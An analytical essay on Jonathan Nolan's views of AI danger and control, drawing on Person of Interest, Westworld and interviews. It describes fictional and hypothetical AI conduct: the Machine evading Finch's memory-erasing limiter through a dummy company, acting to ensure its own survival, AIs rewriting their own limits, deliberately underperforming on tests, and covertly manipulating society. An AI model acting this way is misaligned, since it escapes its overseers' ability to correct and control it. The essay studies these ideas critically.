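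His warnings about work and persuasion have come true only in part. He said at Sundance that AI would displace whole categories of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. That is a serious loss for one group, but it isn't the general displacement he described.

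He also predicted that AI manipulation of public sentiment would be "a disaster." In a test of seven chatbots before the 2026 American midterm elections, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). This supports his fear that people would be misled, though by mistakes rather than the deliberate manipulation he had in mind.

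The claim about a sentient species is harder to check, because sentience is the capacity to feel, which reasoning tests don't measure. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the AI founders Nolan sought out, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Both positions appear in Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). Nolan did not tell Semafor why he chose the word "sentient," and he may have meant only "intelligent."

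### Whether stories like his spread fear

A writer who thinks the danger is real has a reason to frighten people, but critics can fairly ask how that fear affects them. *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction* (Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez, 2016) raises this objection to *Person of Interest*, drawing on the sociologist Frank Furedi. He argues that after September 11 Western societies stopped asking how likely a disaster was and began acting on the mere possibility of one.

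Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez found two habits of this kind in the first four seasons. The first is that anyone might turn out to be the enemy, because the Machine doesn't indicate whether a number belongs to a victim or a killer. The second is that ordinary people can do almost nothing for themselves. By their count, the numbers in the third season belonged to 20 victims and only one perpetrator, and most victims could only be scared and then grateful. The heroes never consider political action, and even Vigilance, the one group of citizens that fights back, turns out to be a creation of Decima. They conclude that although the series criticizes the government, it teaches precaution and silence.

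The details about Vigilance and the victims are hard to dispute, but their article is mainly about terrorism and surveillance, and it treats AI as one more power over people. It also interprets the episodes rather than studying viewers, so it can't show that anyone who watched felt more helpless. A little evidence points the other way. Amy Acker, who plays Root, told Maass that she now hesitated when her phone prompted her to share her location, and often refused. That is a small act of resistance, though she was promoting the show when she described it.

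Nolan says in the documentary that Hollywood had "cried wolf" about AI so often that the public had stopped paying attention. He thought the subject now felt silly, like something out of a bad movie, and that people would therefore be "blindsided" when it turned out to be true.

In January 2015, Nolan told Gizmodo that he admired dystopias such as George Orwell's *1984* but found them "distancing", because their worlds were so strange that it was hard to relate to them. *Person of Interest* is set in a recognizable New York to avoid this. In the documentary, he quotes an old line that science fiction is "a lie that tells the truth", and such a lie only works if viewers can see their own lives in it.

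This answers the charge of exaggeration better than the charge of helplessness. Setting a danger in familiar streets may make it seem more real, but it doesn't give people anything to do about it. In the film, Nolan himself compares technology to the weather, which people can't slow down or stop, and says that "we feel powerless." That is very close to the mood that Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez complain about.

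The public later began paying attention. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. It is hard to credit or blame television for that when so many people now use AI themselves.

Some of the people building AI seem to have taken a different lesson from his work. Nolan held the *Westworld* premiere in San Francisco, and Semafor reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI attended. Nolan told Semafor he had spoken with researchers who were basing some of their ideas about AI memory on the reveries, the update that leads the hosts to consciousness and then to revolt. He said he wasn't sure whether to be alarmed or flattered. He didn't name the researchers, so his account is the only source for this claim.

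## His views on controlling powerful AI

Nolan said much more about how people might fail to control a powerful AI than about how they could succeed. When he spoke about the real world, he mostly worried that people would recognize such a system too late or not at all. His remarks about restraining an AI mostly explain Finch's choices in *Person of Interest*, and Plageman gave some of the clearest explanations of those choices.

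### Finding out too late

Nolan told Press and Appearances that he took from Kurzweil the idea that by the time builders know a machine has caught up with them, it is probably twice as smart as they are. He called this a "fascinating conundrum" for AI researchers. If that is right, a machine could already outwit anyone who waited to test it before choosing safeguards.

He said this was true "by definition", but whether it is true depends on how long the builders take to notice. Suppose a machine's ability doubles every two years, as in Moore's law. It would be twice as smart as its builders two years after matching them, so the claim holds only if they take two years to notice the match. If they tested it every three months, it would be at most about 9% ahead when they found out. The conundrum is serious if ability grows much faster than that, or if the tests are bad. They could well be bad,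 because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence and a machine might have a reason to do badly on purpose.

In the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (the script is on The Film Collaborative's website), Nolan gave a simpler reason, that the first AI might not look like the ones in films. He argued that Google had created "not a search engine but a godhead", which people could ask anything, and that they would one day wonder "how did we miss it?" But people did notice Google and used it every day. They just didn't call it AI, which is very different from losing control of it.

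His other example was the board game Go. He recalled predictions in old New York Times articles that computers would need a hundred years to master it. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top player 3–0 in 2017. This is good evidence that people can badly misjudge when a machine will acquire an ability. But DeepMind announced the match in advance and showed it online, so it is poor evidence that people would overlook the ability.

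### Finch's limiter

In the interviews, "limiter" refers to Finch's restrictions on the Machine, the harshest of which is amnesia. Finch realized the Machine was developing an identity and feelings for him. It had even arranged for him to meet Grace, the love of his life. This frightened him, so he programmed it to delete its memories and identity every night, as Gizmodo explained after the episode. According to the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki, it restarts 1.618 seconds after midnight with only its core code and the relevant numbers.

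Finch restricts the Machine's memory but leaves it able to send messages and hire people. The Machine uses these abilities to get round the restriction through a dummy company, where it prints out its memories in encrypted form every night and employees type them back in every day.

At Comic-Con in 2013, Nolan said that Finch had made a life and then "turned it back into a machine by preventing it from growing," which sounds like a criticism of Finch. He called growth a defining part of life on Earth. In the same session, Gizmodo reported, he also described Finch as a man who had anticipated the problems of surveillance and decided to build an AI and "lock it completely away." These two restrictions have different purposes. Nolan had his own reasons for liking the idea of locking the Machine away, which protects the public from officials who would misuse what it knows. When he talked about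 Finch stopping its growth by erasing its memory, which protects people from the Machine itself, he pointed out what the Machine lost.

In The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook*, Plageman gave the fullest account of the second purpose. He said Finch had never been comfortable with building something more intelligent than people and expecting "that we could still actually control it." That doubt led him to add the limiter. Root wanted him to remove it because the team was losing to Samaritan, "a much more diabolical creation." Plageman said that when Finch has to rebuild the Machine in the last season, Root questions the point of limiting it again.

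Root had once wanted to free the Machine because she believed it was alive. By 2016 she also had a strategic argument, which is harder to answer. A restricted AI may lose to an unrestricted rival, and then its builder's caution has protected nobody. But her argument depends on whether she is right to trust the Machine. If it cares about people, the limiter is causing deaths, but otherwise removing the limiter gives the world a second Samaritan.

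Nolan told Gizmodo in 2013 that nobody could argue the Machine wasn't benevolent, because it was saving people. The following spring, in the third season, the Machine ordered the team to kill a congressman who was about to help bring Samaritan online. They let him live, and Samaritan came online. Plageman told Give Me My Remote that the order left Finch disillusioned with his creation. Root could just as easily have concluded that the Machine was right and the team should have listened.

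The plot also makes Root's case look stronger than it would be in general. Samaritan is already running, so Finch can no longer try to get every builder to accept the same limits so that none is at a disadvantage. Competition can also weaken an AI's restraint even if its limiter stays on. Plageman told Gizmodo in 2015 that the Machine wasn't originally coded for drastic acts such as crashing the stock market and might decide against them, but that he was interested in what it would have to do "to ensure its own survival."

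In the documentary, Nolan also asked what happens when a humanlike creature discovers that it can adjust its own loyalty, courage, avarice and cunning. He was probably thinking of Maeve, a host in *Westworld* who makes two technicians change her settings, but the question applies to real software too, because a limiter gives little protection once the AI can rewrite it.

### Many AIs instead of one

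Nolan predicted that the real world would have many AIs. In May 2014 he told Gizmodo that his credentials as an anthropologist, computer scientist and historian were dubious, and then objected to the idea of "convergence", in which all machine intelligence joins into one mind and people upload their own minds into it. He said new forms of life had seldom converged, so he expected a short or very long period of "competing organisms online." He didn't think this would be any safer. He used Greer's word "pantheon" for these intelligences and said they would use people against each other.

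He repeated the point in Give Me My Remote's *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 4 Finale* (2015), where he called the singularity "oversimplified" and said he preferred "diversity and multiplicity." But the singularity usually means change that nobody can predict, which doesn't settle how many AIs there will be, so Nolan could have accepted the idea and still expected many AIs.

The biology is shakier than he made it sound. He told Gizmodo that when life appeared on Earth "it wasn't one thing" but an explosion of different forms. As far as biologists can tell, everything alive today descends from a single ancestral population, and most life stayed microscopic for about three billion years. He probably meant the Cambrian explosion, about 540 million years ago, although the word printed in the 2014 interview is "cretaceous", a period that began nearly 400 million years later. If other kinds of life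 arose early on, they left no known descendants, and our own ancestors may have outcompeted them. Different forms of life have also merged at times. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from bacteria that began living inside another microbe.

Animals also diversified partly because they lived in different places and could pass their genes only to their offspring. Software can copy itself exactly, and companies can copy each other's methods within months. This could produce many AIs that are nearly alike, or let one spread everywhere. The analogy does support the modest conclusion that AI needn't arrive as a single system. Nolan was right about that, since several companies had powerful models by 2026.

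His forecast of a pantheon is also hard to combine with the conundrum from Kurzweil, because faster growth in AI ability raises the danger of finding out too late and also makes a pantheon less likely. If two AIs both double in ability every two years and one starts six months late, it always has about 84% of the leader's ability, which is close enough to compete. If they double every week, the same delay leaves the leader about 67 million times ahead. Nick Bostrom similarly argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a fast enough takeoff could give the first project a decisive advantage over all others.

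In 2015, Gizmodo asked Nolan whether Samaritan would try to stop other AIs from being built. He said it might want to destroy its rivals early, or it might be "cultivating them." He left the question open because the writers liked a messy world in which "intelligence begins to emerge in quiet places." That is a good reason to include several AIs in a story, but it isn't evidence that several would emerge in reality.

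Plageman compared the conflict between Samaritan and the Machine to the Cold War, telling Give Me My Remote that both would have operatives around the world, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Nolan drew a comparison with the spread of the atomic bomb, and told Gizmodo that Cold War spying had helped this along. The nuclear powers held back partly because each could retaliate, but the Machine is weaker than Samaritan and in hiding, so Samaritan has much less reason to hold back.

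In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the film that inspired the second Machine, American and Soviet computers link up and rule humanity together, which is the convergence that Nolan thought unlikely.

### Control that nobody sees

In January 2015, Nolan told Gizmodo that a war between AIs might go unnoticed. He said people had attributed natural events to gods for thousands of years, then learned that "weather is weather." He argued that modern people would therefore be very unlikely to suspect an invisible hand in their markets, politics or personal lives, as long as the AIs were fairly subtle. He also thought people had grown so used to the idea of conspiracy that they might refuse to believe in a real one of that size. Plenty of people do believe in hidden hands, though, and they would probably be the first to say that an AI was in charge, whether or not it was true.

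He developed this idea in May of that year in TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections*. In the fourth season's finale, an intelligence official called Control tries to prevent what she thinks is a bombing of the Supreme Court. Samaritan's real plan is to quietly kill the people it considers disruptive or disloyal. Nolan said that since Snowden, people had resigned themselves to somebody digging around in their personal lives. He asked whether they would know if somebody used that information to "subtly reorder things around" them. He called a dystopia that people can't see "terrifying" because everything would look great to them. He was describing a question for the next season, not claiming that this had happened.

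It is hard to see what could count against such a claim, since both disorder and order fit it. Nolan told Gizmodo that during the AI war the world sees chaos while "a dark structure" emerges, but in the version he gave TVLine, things look great.

The claim is easier to test if it includes the chips and electricity a superintelligence would need. The show's writers knew about these needs: Semafor mentions a gunfight over game consoles for their graphics chips, and Samaritan's large-scale theft of generators. Chip sales and electricity use leave records, and an investigator who could account for most of the world's large computers would have decent evidence that no secret superintelligence was running on them. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since the Machine hides in the national power grid.

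The influence of a system that everybody knows about is even easier to test. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some cheerful posts from one group of users and some gloomy ones from another, nearly 700,000 people in all. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 that the first group's own posts became gloomier and the second group's more cheerful. The effect was tiny, but the users didn't know about the experiment, and the public learned of it only because the researchers published their results.

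This is much closer to what Nolan said when he wasn't explaining a plot. In the documentary he described a "networked intelligence that watches us", knows everything about people and starts trying to change them. He joked to WBUR that everyone would welcome robot overlords who looked like the stars of *Westworld*, but that "the ones we've gotten instead are your Facebook feed." Unseen control of this kind doesn't require a secret superintelligence, and it is the version that evidence supports.

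### Companies and regulation

Nolan was already worried about who owned people's data in January 2014, when he told Gizmodo that Mark Zuckerberg knew more about people than most intelligence agencies did and that the public underestimated this power. He said Raúl Castro had needed to recruit a million people for a spy network in Cuba, which only a government could afford, whereas a small company with a traffic app could now gather "transformative amounts" of data. He expected private firms to take over work from the CIA and the NSA, as military contractors had taken over building camps and bases.

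Nolan found it bizarre that people trusted Google more than the NSA. "Nobody thinks Google knows less than the NSA," he said. He added that a company whose slogan was "Don't be evil" was suggesting that it was capable of evil.

Nolan was right that collecting data had become cheap. He and Plageman overstated the decline of governments when they described a "post-nation state world." As PRISM had shown, every large private collection of data also gave the government more data to request.

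Private ownership matters for control because an AI's restrictions depend on whoever can change them. Finch at least wanted the Machine to have limits. Nolan told Gizmodo that a big question about Samaritan was what "precepts and ideas" Greer had given it beyond its original code.

In 2018 he complained to WBUR that "there's no government agency tasked with monitoring [AI] or regulating it". This is the closest he came to proposing a policy in these interviews, which run from 2011 to 2025. He didn't say what powers such an agency should have, and he never asked for a particular law, a licence for developers or a halt to research. Governments have since addressed his complaint to some extent. Britain set up an institute to test advanced AI in 2023, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024.

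In the same interview, Joy warned against assuming that "if we created it, we'll always be able to control it." She was talking about a human habit of inventing things without slowing down.

### Erased memories in *Westworld*

The park in Nolan and Joy's Westworld controls its hosts by erasing their memories, as Finch did with the Machine. A wiped host meets the next guest without fear or a grudge, until the reveries undo the erasure. Gizmodo noted in 2014 that Samaritan also came to life after its creator had repeatedly erased its memories. Erasing memories fails as a means of control in all three cases, but Nolan helped write all three, so they are not evidence that it would fail in a real system.

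Wiping a host's memory also makes it easier for people to ignore what they have done to it. Nolan told NPR that viewers stopped caring about the characters when the editors slowed the hosts' responses or dimmed the light in Evan Rachel Wood's eyes. He was struck by how readily people extend empathy and take it away. Judging a machine by its face can also lead people to the opposite mistake, and Nolan warned that an AI with a friendly face could easily manipulate them.

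Real language models usually start a new conversation with no memory of the last one, unless their developers add a way to store it. Developers add memory mainly to make a model more useful, and doing so doesn't release anything hidden in it. Semafor's headline that *Westworld* is "helping build" AI goes further than Nolan's remark about researchers who draw on the reveries. The show's link between memory and consciousness was invented for the plot, so a lab that borrowed the idea would have no reason to expect the same result.

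### Living with a free AI

Nolan didn't assume that an AI without restrictions would turn on people. He called himself a "techno-optimist" at Comic-Con in 2013 and said he had read a lot of dystopian fiction about AI but hardly ever found a benevolent AI in it. Gizmodo's reporter suggested an exception, the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. These are vastly intelligent AIs that run the ships and habitats of a rich interstellar civilization, where people live more or less as they please.

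The reporter, not Nolan, made the comparison, but it fits the end of *Person of Interest* well. People in the Culture couldn't overpower a Mind, so they rely on its goodwill. Finch's surviving friends are in a similar position when the Machine comes back. In TV Insider's *The 'Person of Interest' Bosses on the Series Finale's Farewells* (2016), Nolan said that if the arc of the series belonged to anyone, it belonged to the Machine, which was "learning how to deploy those powers gracefully." He didn't say how Finch could have known in advance that the Machine would learn to do so.
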